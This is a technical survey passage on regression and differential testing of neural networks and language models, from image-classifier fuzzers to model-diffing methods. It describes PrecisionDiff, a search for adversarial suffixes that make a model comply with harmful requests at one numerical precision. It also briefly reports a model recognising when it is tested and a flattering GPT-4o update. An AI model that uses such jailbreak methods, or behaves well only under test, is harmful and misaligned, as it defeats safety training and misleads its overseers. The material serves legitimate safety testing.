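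DRfuzz, from *Regression Fuzzing for Deep Learning Systems* by You, Wang and colleagues (2023), does this by altering labelled images. Its search works roughly as follows:

1. It takes an image from a pool of starting inputs and alters it.
2. It uses the discriminator of a GAN to reject results that look unrealistic.
3. It runs both versions on the altered image. If the old version still gives the original label and the new one does not, it saves the image as a regression fault.
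4. If there is no regression but the gap between the versions' outputs has grown, it adds the altered image to the pool.

For example, suppose the old version assigns a probability of 0.98 to the correct answer for a picture of a 4, and the new version assigns 0.95. Blurring the picture reduces these to 0.96 and 0.84. Both versions still classify it as a 4, but the gap has grown from 0.03 to 0.12, so the blurred picture goes into the pool. Rotating the blurred picture slightly reduces the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.42, and the new version now classifies it as a 9. Either change alone might not have produced this disagreement. Keeping such pictures in the pool lets the search build on changes that affect the new version more than the old one.

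DFLARE, the tool for compressed copies, also looks for a growing difference in confidence, but it accepts a disagreement in either direction, while DRfuzz accepts only those in which the old version appears to be right. DRfuzz also searches for varied faults rather than many examples of the same one.

You, Wang and colleagues tested DRfuzz on four kinds of update: training on more data, training on adversarial examples, fixing known errors and pruning. On average, it found 6.4 times as many regression faults as DeepHunter and 12.8 times as many as DiffChaser. These gains are partly due to the choice of competitors. DeepHunter uses neuron coverage to test a single network, and DiffChaser looks for inputs about which a network is uncertain. Neither directly searches for inputs on which the new version does worse than the old one. The result is therefore good evidence for using the gap between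 versions to guide a search, but weaker evidence for the rest of DRfuzz's design.

DRfuzz also assumes that altering an image never changes its correct label. If an alteration turns a 4 into a clear 9 and only the new version classifies it as 9, DRfuzz records a regression fault even though the new version is right. The discriminator can't prevent this, because a clear 9 looks realistic. Many of DRfuzz's images were also invalid in the blind study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, so a person should check a sample of the reported faults before anyone uses the fault count to judge an update.

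A search designed to separate two networks will probably find regressions between any two training runs. To measure this background rate, a tester can run the same search, with the same starting images and time limit, on the old version and a retrained copy of it. Regressions in the new version are evidence against the update only if their number is well above the number found in the retrained copy.

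### Choosing what to label first

Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, give the example of a hospital that has updated a model for predicting which patients will return to intensive care. Checking one prediction may take a physician 10 to 15 minutes, so the hospital can check only a few of its thousands of records. Their method, RiskBlend, ranks unlabelled inputs so that regressions appear early in the list. It combines four signals:

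- **Prediction shift** is the change in the predicted probability between the versions.
- **Boundary shift** combines that change with whether the predicted class changed and how close the probabilities are to the decision boundary.
- **History** measures how close the input is to known regressions in a labelled validation set.
- **Neighbourhood change** measures how the most similar training examples differ between the versions.

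An input whose probability moves from 0.55 to 0.45 gets a higher boundary-shift score than one whose probability moves from 0.95 to 0.65. The second change is three times as large, but only the first changes the input's class. RiskBlend gives more weight to the signals that were better at finding regressions in the validation set.

Srinivasan and Raphael judged the rankings by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If a list of *n* inputs contains *m* regressions at positions T₁ to Tₘ, then

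APFD = 1 − (T₁ + … + Tₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

A list of 100 inputs with regressions at positions 1 and 5 scores 0.975, and a random order scores about 0.5. RiskBlend was tested on four two-class tasks, including predicting hospital readmissions and credit card defaults, with five types of classifier and four kinds of update. It had the highest score in all 80 combinations of task, classifier and update, and its average on each dataset was between 0.86 and 0.96. DeepGini, which ranks inputs by the new version's uncertainty alone, was usually the strongest alternative and scored roughly 0.13 to 0.22 lower on average.

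This is convincing evidence that a tester should use the old version as well as the new one, but not that the tester needs all four signals. A much simpler method is to label the disagreements first, in random order. This scores about 1 − *d*/2, where *d* is the share of inputs on which the versions disagree. On the credit card data, about 14 per cent of inputs were regressions. If repairs were equally common, *d* would be 0.28 and the simple method would score 0.86, the same as RiskBlend. On the bank marketing data, where about 3.6 per cent were regressions, the same assumption gives a score of 0.96, again about the same as RiskBlend. The actual number of repairs may have been different, and Srinivasan and Raphael did not include this simple method in their comparison.

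Removing boundary shift, the only one of RiskBlend's signals that directly includes a change of class, lowered the score by 0.03 to 0.07. Removing neighbourhood change made almost no difference, and removing prediction shift slightly improved the result. RiskBlend may be more useful for choosing among disagreements when there are too many to label, but the experiments did not measure this separately. The experiments also used tabular data and no neural networks, so the results may not hold for image classifiers.

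### Training to prevent regressions

A developer can also reduce regressions by adding a training penalty for differences between the new version and the old one. The Xi'an Jiaotong researchers combined such a penalty with another technique meant to preserve accuracy. For a changed seed, the combination reduced the average regression rate from 1.53 to 0.69 per cent.

Yan and colleagues call training that aims for both fewer errors and fewer regressions positive-congruent training. Their main method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective for each example:

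[α + β × (1 if the old version was right, otherwise 0)] × D(new, old)

D measures how far the new version's outputs are from the old version's. With the preferred settings of α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty counts six times as much on examples that the old version got right. The table shows results on ImageNet, where the old version was a ResNet-18 with an error rate of 30.24 per cent. The repairs can be calculated from the error rates and the regressions.

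| New version | Training | Error rate (%) | Regressions (%) | Repairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 30.29 | 6.44 | 6.39 |
| ResNet-18 | Focal distillation | 30.47 | 2.35 | 2.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 25.85 | 4.89 | 9.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Focal distillation | 26.53 | 2.92 | 6.63 |

For the upgrade to the larger ResNet-50, focal distillation prevented about 1,000 regressions among the 50,000 validation images, but also about 1,300 repairs. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the slight increase in error rate. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a new error is than an old one that remains.

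Focal distillation was meant to make the new version copy the old one where the old one was right, but the new version also kept more of the old one's errors. Both versions were wrong on 20.96 per cent of images after ordinary training and on 23.61 per cent after focal distillation. The old version is therefore likely to be less useful as a reference for finding the new version's remaining errors after focal distillation. Copying the old version only where it was right worked much less well in the retraining experiment, reducing regressions from 6.44 to 5.25 per cent.

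Ensembles avoid some of this trade-off. When Yan and colleagues averaged the outputs of 16 ResNet-18s for each version, the regression rate fell to 1.70 per cent and the error rate to about 26 per cent. However, running 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computation as running one. Ensembles are also less effective when the randomness comes from the data. In the chemistry experiments, averaging networks trained on the same resample did not consistently reduce disagreement, but averaging those trained on five different resamples reduced it by 40 to 54 per cent.

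Adding new classes causes another kind of regression, in which an input from an old class receives the label of a new one. When Yan and colleagues expanded a classifier from 500 to 1,000 classes, focal distillation reduced regressions only from 8.05 per cent to between 7.07 and 7.37 per cent. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) therefore add a constant to the scores of the new classes during training and remove it afterwards. To compensate for the constant, the network must learn to separate the old classes by a wider margin. It also learns from both the old version and an ordinary new one, to limit the loss of accuracy on the new classes. In one ImageNet experiment, this method reduced regressions from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent, while the overall error rate barely changed, from 32.88 to 32.76 per cent.

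Developers can also keep the old version in use. *Lightweight Approaches to DNN Regression Error Reduction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines the two versions' predictions after adjusting their uncertainties to a common scale. This needs no retraining, but the system must run both networks on every input. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits regressions in a model that learns when not to answer, by controlling how many previously correct answers it withholds.

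### Updates in deployed systems

Li and colleagues report that regressions are common when companies upgrade networks in production. Public records rarely allow counts as precise as those from the experiments, because identifying a regression requires both versions' answers to the same inputs.

Waymo's recall of its driverless taxis, which had driven past school buses displaying their stop warnings, illustrates the difficulty. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. The starting date suggests that the August update introduced the fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and no collisions. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November.

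These dates do not prove that the fault was a regression, since the earlier software might have made the same mistake in the same situations. They also don't show whether a neural network was responsible. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later examined more school bus incidents in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026, so the November fix had not ended the problem. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses through both the July and August software would test more directly whether the update made the system worse.

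Developers can make this comparison before a release by running the new version in shadow. Both versions receive the same live inputs, but the system acts only on the old version's answers. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of machine learning engineers, describes evaluation as continuing through several stages of deployment. A shadow run can be one of these stages, before a release to some users.

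A shadow run tests the new version on the inputs it will receive in deployment, but only the old version's outputs are used, so the new version's mistakes harm nobody. Labels are still needed to tell which disagreements are regressions, but labeling a random sample of a few hundred is enough to estimate their share. In some tasks the label arrives later without extra work, for example when a hospital learns whether a patient was readmitted.

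A shadow run is less informative when the network's outputs affect its later inputs. If a new steering network would have turned left where the old one went straight, the run records the disagreement, but the car still goes straight and the new network receives inputs only from the old one's route. A developer needs a simulator or a controlled road test to find out what would have happened after the turn.

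## Comparing language models

To compare language models, a tester needs a definition of disagreement that ignores harmless differences in wording. Two versions of a classifier disagree when they give the same input different labels, but two language models can answer a prompt in almost entirely different words without either being wrong. If both write a short speech for a retirement party, for example, the speeches will differ and both may be good.

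A single language model can also give different replies to the same input. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually by drawing at random from the likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, which should make its replies repeatable. But replies from commercial services can still vary because of hidden operations on their servers, as Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) point out in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*.

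Reading thousands of long replies is slow, so testers often have another language model judge them. This judge is a pseudo-oracle, and because language models' errors are correlated, it may accept mistakes that it would also have made.

### Three workable definitions

Each definition below needs a control run, in which the tester measures how much a model disagrees with itself when nothing has changed.

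| Disagreement | How to detect it | Same-model control |
|---|---|---|
| Different final answer | Extract the chosen option or number, or run the code against tests | Ask one model every question twice and count the changes |
| Refusal against compliance | Classify each reply as a refusal or an attempt to help | Repeat each request to one model and count the switches |
| A difference that predicts which model wrote the reply | Describe the difference in words, then use the description to identify the authors of new replies | Split one model's replies into two groups and check that the description does no better than chance |

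The control can change the result completely, because even identical models can disagree when their replies are sampled. If model A gives answer c to a question with probability p_c, and model B gives it with probability q_c, one reply from each will differ with probability 1 − Σ p_c q_c. Two identical models that are right 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise give the same wrong answer, will differ in 42 per cent of comparisons.

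To remove this background, the tester can subtract the average rate at which each model disagrees with itself. The remainder is

½ Σ (p_c − q_c)²

which is zero only if both models give every answer equally often. If B's chance of being right falls from 70 to 40 per cent, the two models differ 54 per cent of the time. Their rates of disagreement with themselves are 42 and 48 per cent, so the excess is only 9 percentage points. Even a large change can be hard to see in single replies, so it is better to sample each model several times.

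A tester can also convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the lists. This distance shows how much two replies differ, but not how they differ or whether either is wrong. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) applied this method to 32 models and 10,000 prompts, and found that models from different families have become more alike over time. If this continues, a model from another company may become less useful as a reference.

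### One model at two numerical precisions

*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PrecisionDiff, a tool that searches for prompts that a model refuses at one numerical precision but complies with at another. A network's numbers can be stored in several formats. Bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 covers a wider range and float16 records finer detail. Int16 and int8 store integers in 16 and 8 bits. A developer may test a model's safety in one format and then run it in another that needs fewer computing resources, assuming that the rounding makes no difference.

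PrecisionDiff starts with a harmful request from a standard test collection, adds text to the end, and changes that text step by step to make one copy of the model more likely to refuse and the other more likely to comply. DeepXplore also pushes networks toward different outputs, but it can change a pixel by a small amount. Tokens can't be changed this way, so PrecisionDiff uses gradients from both copies to choose candidate replacements and then tests them.

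The main experiment used 50 requests and four open models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, Mistral, Vicuna and Guanaco. A search succeeded if the higher-precision copy refused and the other complied. On average, searches succeeded for 84 per cent of requests when the copies used bfloat16 and float16, and for nearly all when they used int16 and int8. The lowest rate for any model and pair of formats was 64 per cent.

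In a shorter run on Llama 2, PrecisionDiff succeeded for 68 per cent of requests and a standard attack on a single copy for 8 per cent. On Vicuna, the standard attack improved to 50 per cent, while PrecisionDiff reached 72 per cent. Random search and two methods based on random changes never exceeded 8 per cent on either model. This fits the earlier results for compressed image classifiers, where attacks on one network rarely made it disagree with its compressed copy.

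In the control, two copies at the same precision gave identical outputs, so the difference in precision alone caused the disagreements in the main experiment, which used no random sampling. Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 90 per cent or more with sampling switched on, but these are harder to interpret because a model that samples may refuse a request once and comply the next time at the same precision. A tester would need to collect repeated replies at each precision to separate the effect of precision from that of sampling.

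The success rates also don't measure how often precision matters in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues write that changing the precision alone lets more than two-thirds of harmful requests get past a model's safety training, but each success also needed text that a search had optimised for that purpose. They check for compliance by looking for standard phrases in the first sentence, so they could count a harmless reply that opens agreeably as a success.

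A fixed safety benchmark run in one format cannot reveal these disagreements. Running it in both formats would help only if it happened to include prompts that one copy refuses and the other complies with. PrecisionDiff searches for such prompts directly, but it ignores any prompt that makes both copies comply, which may be the more serious failure. It also needs the model's weights. When the researchers reversed the roles of bfloat16 and float16, the search still succeeded for 52 to 72 per cent of requests, so a developer cannot solve the problem by choosing the safer of the two formats.

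### Describing differences from the replies alone

PrecisionDiff looks for one kind of disagreement that the tester has chosen in advance. After an update, a tester may not know what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of finding unknown differences using only the models' replies. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their simple baseline then works as follows:

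1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of replies and lists the differences.
2. A clustering program groups similar differences from the whole set.
3. Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model B uses more tables".
4. The program assigns the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's differences, and drops the group if that majority is under 65 per cent.

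The alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or style. A third model processes all the replies, and the method identifies features that are active more often for one model's replies than for the other's. Gemini then turns these features into hypotheses as well.

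The researchers tested the hypotheses on replies to 500 new prompts. For each pair of replies, Gemini judged which one fitted the hypothesis better, or whether the hypothesis applied to neither. It was not told which model the hypothesis named. The frequency f is the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies, and the accuracy a is the share of those pairs in which it picks out the right model. Earlier work combined them into one score, f(2a − 1). That score is 0.1 both for a hypothesis that applies to 10 per cent of pairs and is always right, and for one that applies to every pair but is right only 55 per cent of the time. Keeping the two numbers separate lets a tester find rare but reliable differences.

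Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The baseline method produced the hypothesis that the copy gives unethical or dangerous advice. This hypothesis applied to only 3.4 per cent of the new pairs (about 17 of 500), but it correctly identified the copy in all of them. The feature-based method also found the harmful advice, but only the baseline detected that the copy's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

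The baseline and the feature-based method both found undocumented formatting changes between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The baseline described more frequent tables, while the feature-based method identified the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. A direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. For this pair, the feature-based hypotheses were somewhat more accurate on average (72 per cent against 63), perhaps because they described details that are easier to check. Overall, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency, so a tester has little reason to start with the feature-based method, which is more complicated.

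Neither method found the main difference in a third pair, Gemma 2 and a copy trained to assume that its user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this assumption. Even when the researchers sampled 200 replies to each, fewer than 7 per cent of the replies showed it, and the models did not differ significantly. The copy did show the assumption on prompts written to elicit it, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding. A comparison of replies can therefore miss a change if the prompts don't bring it out.

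The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also unreliable on this point. Two travel articles advised modest clothing "especially for women", but it labelled only one of them as assuming a female reader. It also wrote the hypotheses it was judging, so it could miss a difference it tends to overlook at any stage. In the comparison of Gemini releases, it belonged to the same family as both models. Table counts and length measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on the judge.

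### Testing whether a described difference is real

When many hypotheses are tested, some will seem to work by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that corrects for this. The method groups prompts by subject. For each group, a language model is given about 20 pairs of replies from the two models being compared and proposes one hypothesis about how they differ. Another model is then given new replies one at a time, without being told which model wrote them, and uses the hypothesis to score how likely each is to come from the first of the two models. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models well enough after a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent.

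The AUC measures the strength of each difference. It is the probability that a random reply from the first model scores higher than a random reply from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed for three kinds of change, averaged over three runs. Persona prompts cover values and personality, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and BOLD contains short texts for models to continue, many about people.

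| Change to the model | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 trained on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3 with ten facts edited | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.67 |

The fact-editing result is the best evidence that this method can find differences that a fixed benchmark misses. A standard persona test, which measures how strongly a model favours "yes" or "no", showed almost no change after the edits. But the edited model's longer replies often shifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, the capital of Albania, so the edits had apparently affected topics well beyond the facts they targeted.

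The zero in the last row shows that the method does not always report differences. This test isn't a full same-model control, since the model had changed, and the BOLD prompts did show that it completed factual texts less well. The AUC for those differences averaged only 0.59, so they were mild. Pope and colleagues also warn that a hypothesis can pass without being right in every detail. If the hypothesis is that one model is more cautious and writes longer replies, length alone may be enough to identify which model wrote a reply.

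### Comparing internal representations

Some differences between models do not appear in the replies a tester collects, so *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. Further training can shift these probabilities without changing a model's replies, even on subjects unrelated to the training. Crosscoders compare the models' internal activity rather than their outputs.

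A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a direction in each model's activations, and together these directions reconstruct the activations of both models. This makes it possible to compare models with different architectures, whose individual neurons don't correspond.

Standard crosscoders tend to find features that the models share, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserve some features for each model and leave the rest shared. They trained this version on 100 million matched pairs of activations, using web text and chat conversations.

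The researchers first compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Qwen's reserved features included one for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. A second comparison found a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but not in a version of Qwen3 trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. Because of earlier work, the researchers had expected to find political features, but they had not expected the copyright feature.

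The researchers used steering to connect the features to behaviour, adding a feature's direction to a model's activity or subtracting it while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Increasing the party feature made it write propaganda, and reducing the feature made it give a more truthful answer. Increasing GPT-OSS's copyright feature made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Reducing the feature stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

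For the two main political features, Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the steering at several strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the replies. Each feature strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other. This is good evidence that the features can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence that they cause the models' ordinary replies to differ, since steering can push a model's activity further than any normal prompt would.

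Most features that the crosscoder reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true differences, their design found more of them than a standard crosscoder but usually made more false discoveries. They consider this acceptable for a first screening, because steering can later rule out the false discoveries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that further training can rotate a feature's direction, which makes an old feature look new. A model may also have a concept even if the corresponding feature is missing from its list.

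The results also depend on the random seed. When the researchers trained the crosscoder three times on Llama and Qwen, the party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. Comparing a model with itself would also be a useful control, because the design reserves features for each model in advance and would probably fill some of them even if the two models were identical.

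Crosscoders can suggest a difference that no benchmark question covers, such as the copyright refusals. They cannot reveal a fault that both models represent in the same way, because it would appear among the shared features. They also need access to both models' internal activity, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models.

### What changes between releases

Yu and colleagues used a labelled test to look for regressions in models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They changed only the model, not the instructions, and compared its grades with human ones. The table shows six model updates with UMBRELA, a prompt that asks for the grade directly. The accuracies are for queries from 2019, and the regressions are for queries from 2019 and 2020 together.

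| Update | Accuracy before and after (%) | Regressions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0 → 46.7 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7 → 47.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8 → 54.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0 → 35.9 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 58.1 → 42.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8 → 35.6 | 28.0 |

Yu and colleagues describe the last figure, 28 per cent, as the share of GPT-4o mini's correct grades that GPT-5 mini got wrong. That cannot be right, because losing 28 per cent of the correct grades would lower accuracy by only about 16 or 17 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 20 to 22. The figures fit if they are shares of all the passages graded. In that case, GPT-5 mini wrongly graded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o mini had graded correctly.

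The effect also depended on the prompt. The EXAM prompt has the model answer a set of questions about each passage first. With it, the same GPT update caused regressions on only 11.5 per cent of passages, and accuracy on the 2019 queries rose from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent. Two developers who each tested the update with a different one of the two prompts would have reached opposite conclusions.

As a control, Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times, and its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. This rules out noise as the cause of the changes in accuracy, but noise could still have caused some of the individual regressions, because regressions and repairs can cancel out in the overall accuracy. The 2.3 per cent figure for the smallest Gemini update therefore needs a control that counts changes in individual grades between runs of the same model.

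*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) controls for noise on individual questions. Four small open models, two versions each of Llama and Qwen, answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. A question counted as reliably changed if its share of right answers differed between versions by more than an estimate of the noise. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but while 11.0 per cent of questions reliably improved, 10.3 per cent reliably got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3 per cent of questions better and 12.7 per cent worse. The losses were concentrated in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

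In the Llama comparison, asking each question once at temperature 0 missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were not reliable. This is a good reason to sample repeatedly, but the threshold for a reliable change was too low for some questions. Cacioli used the same noise estimate for all questions in a pair of models, so a difference of two answers in ten counted as reliable for Llama. If a model is right half the time on a question, two sets of ten answers from it will differ by at least two about half the time. So some of the 425 changes are probably noise, though the typical change was much larger, at five answers in ten. Qwen's losses did not exceed the limit Cacioli found by shuffling the version labels to see what chance would produce.

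In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict regressions without labels on five updates of small open models. Among multiple-choice questions the old version got right, low confidence in the new version predicted regressions well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on their main test. Over all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because low confidence also picks out questions the old version got wrong. For code and difficult mathematics, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text added useful information more often. No single signal worked best for every task or update.

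### Changes in code and in judges

Code is easier to compare than prose because a tester can run it. ReCatcher, a tool by Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), has two models write ten solutions to each programming task. It then tests the solutions for correctness, checks them for problems such as syntax errors and duplicated code, and measures their speed and memory use. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o reduced the share of incorrect solutions by 4 percentage points on short algorithmic problems but increased it by 12 points on tasks that use software libraries. On those tasks, the share with a missing import or declaration rose by 52 points.

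Abbassi and colleagues report an 80 per cent regression in execution time for code from GPT-4o mini compared with code from the more expensive GPT-4o. This figure is the share of algorithmic tasks on which the smaller model's code was significantly slower, and it does not measure how much slower the code was. On the library tasks, the smaller model's code was slower on 15 per cent and faster on 21 per cent.

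*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models keep the tests that programmers write inside their code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests of one kind in Python, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. These changes matter to programmers, but a benchmark that scores only whether the code works would not detect them, because code can run perfectly without its tests.

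Updating a model used as a judge can make the models it scores appear to change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it examined shifted how severely the judges scored essays. The measure of scoring agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. A tester comparing two models should therefore score both with the same version of the judge.

### Comparisons by developers

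Developers can compare versions of a model before anyone outside the company sees them, and they can examine internal activity as well as replies. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its report on testing the model, included an internal comparison of this kind. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, it tracked how signs that the model recognised when it was being tested changed over the course of training. Comparing only the scores from the start and end of training would not show when this tendency appeared, and could lead developers to mistake good behaviour under test for good behaviour in general.

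OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and the company later published an account of what had happened. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that comparing the internal features of the two versions could have revealed the problem before the release. That is plausible but untested, and their own crosscoder would not be the obvious tool, because in preliminary experiments it had difficulty isolating differences between a model and a further-trained copy of it. The GPT-4o update was probably closer to that case than to a comparison of Llama with Qwen. Comparing the two versions' replies to ordinary prompts might have been enough, provided that some of the prompts invited flattery.

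## Using the findings for repair and as safety evidence

Developers can use disagreement inputs to improve a network or as evidence about its safety. It is easy to claim too much in both cases, because the search looks for disagreements but does not measure how often they occur in use.

### What the finds have repaired

The researchers behind four of the tools tried to repair or improve networks with their own finds.

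| Tool | Use of the finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Added 100 finds to the training data of digit classifiers | Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 per cent more than with random or adversarial images |
| DFLARE | Trained a small network to correct a compressed copy's answers | Net reduction in disagreements of 28.56 per cent on average, 48.48 at best |
| DRfuzz | Trained the new version further on its regression faults | Fixed 82.90 per cent of DRfuzz's own finds and about 71 per cent of other tools' finds |
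| DiffGAN | Trained a selector to choose between two classifiers | Picked the right classifier for 79 to 87 per cent of test images |

In the DeepXplore experiment, Pei and colleagues took three classifiers trained on 60,000 digits, added 100 inputs on which the models disagreed, labelled by majority vote, and trained for five more epochs. They compared the result with training on random and adversarial images, which was a good control because extra training can change accuracy whatever images are used. But the size of the advantage is puzzling, because LeNet-4 already scored 98.59 per cent and had only 1.41 points to gain. A larger advantage was possible only if the other images lowered its accuracy, or if the experiment started from a weaker network or used a different test set. The result suggests that inputs found by differential testing can be useful training data, but it isn't a reliable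 measure of how much they help.

Tian and colleagues treated their compressed copies as black boxes, so they could not retrain them. Instead they added DREPAIR, a small network that takes the copy's class probabilities and predicts the original model's answer. If the copy assigns probabilities of 0.52 to 9 and 0.48 to 4, DREPAIR may have learned that the original usually answers 4. For each of the 21 pairs, they trained DREPAIR on 400 starting images and the 400 disagreement inputs made from them, then tested it on another 100 of each. On average it corrected 32.73 per cent of the disagreement inputs and created new disagreements on 4.17 per cent of the starting images.

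Half of the inputs in that test were disagreement inputs, which are far rarer in ordinary data. Suppose that a share *d* of inputs cause a disagreement, and that the layer corrects a share *r* of these and breaks a share *i* of the rest. It reduces the number of disagreements only if *rd* > *i*(1 − *d*), or

d > i/(r + i)

For an 8-bit copy of ResNet-20, *r* was 15.04 per cent and *i* was 0.52 per cent, so the layer helps only if more than 3.3 per cent of inputs cause a disagreement. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the copy and the original disagreed on 62 of 10,000 images. At the same rates, the layer would remove about 9 disagreements and create about 52. This estimate is rough because 0.52 per cent of the starting images is only two or three images. Tian and colleagues did not design the layer for test-set disagreements, but a deployed copy would also receive ordinary images. The layer looks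 safer for three of the digit pairs, on which it created no new disagreements.

The layer also learns to repeat the original's mistakes, because its target is the original's answer instead of the correct label. When Tian and colleagues ran DFLARE again on six repaired copies, it still found a disagreement from every starting image, although it needed about 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries. The repair method did not work for speech recognition, where the layer would have had to choose the right words in the right order from a vocabulary of about 977,000.

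A network can learn to handle the alterations one tool makes without becoming more reliable in general. For DRfuzz, the 71 per cent for inputs that other tools found is therefore a better measure of the repair than the 82.90 per cent for inputs it found itself. Neither figure shows how many new faults the extra training caused.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used images found by DiffGAN to train a selector, which predicts from an image's features which of two digit classifiers will be right and leaves both classifiers unchanged. The selector is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For each pair of classifiers, they trained one selector on 700 images found by DiffGAN and another on 700 found by DRfuzz. They tested both selectors on the same 200 images, half from each tool, after removing images that both classifiers got wrong. The selectors trained on DiffGAN's images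 were right for 79 to 87 per cent of the test images, compared with 70 to 78 per cent for those trained on DRfuzz's.

These figures should be compared with a baseline, because one classifier in each pair was right much more often than the other. By the researchers' counts, always choosing the more accurate classifier would have been right for roughly 66 to 74 per cent of such images. The baseline for the first pair is about 74 per cent, so the selector that scored 87 per cent gained about 13 percentage points and the one that scored 78 per cent gained about 4.

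The benefit on ordinary digits would be small in absolute terms. The first pair disagreed on 82 of the 10,000 test images, and the better classifier made 50 errors. If the selector were right on 87 per cent of those disagreements, it could reduce the errors to about 32 at best. The selector also needs features from a VGG-16, and computing them probably takes more computation than running both digit classifiers. It would make more sense to run both classifiers and use the selector only when they disagree.

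### Why retraining creates new disagreements

In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether retraining could make a network and its quantised copies agree. They found the test images on which the original and any of its copies disagreed, added those images to the training data and trained the original for another 5 or 10 epochs. Then they quantised it again and counted the disagreements on the same test images. They counted the most on CIFAR-10 and iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs.

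| Network | Disagreements before | Still present | New | Disagreements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN (CIFAR-10) | 540 | 47 | 354 | 401 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 536 | 100 | 380 | 480 |
| DenseNet-121 (iWildCam) | 3,834 | 2,230 | 1,094 | 3,324 |
| ResNet-50 (iWildCam) | 469 | 24 | 438 | 462 |

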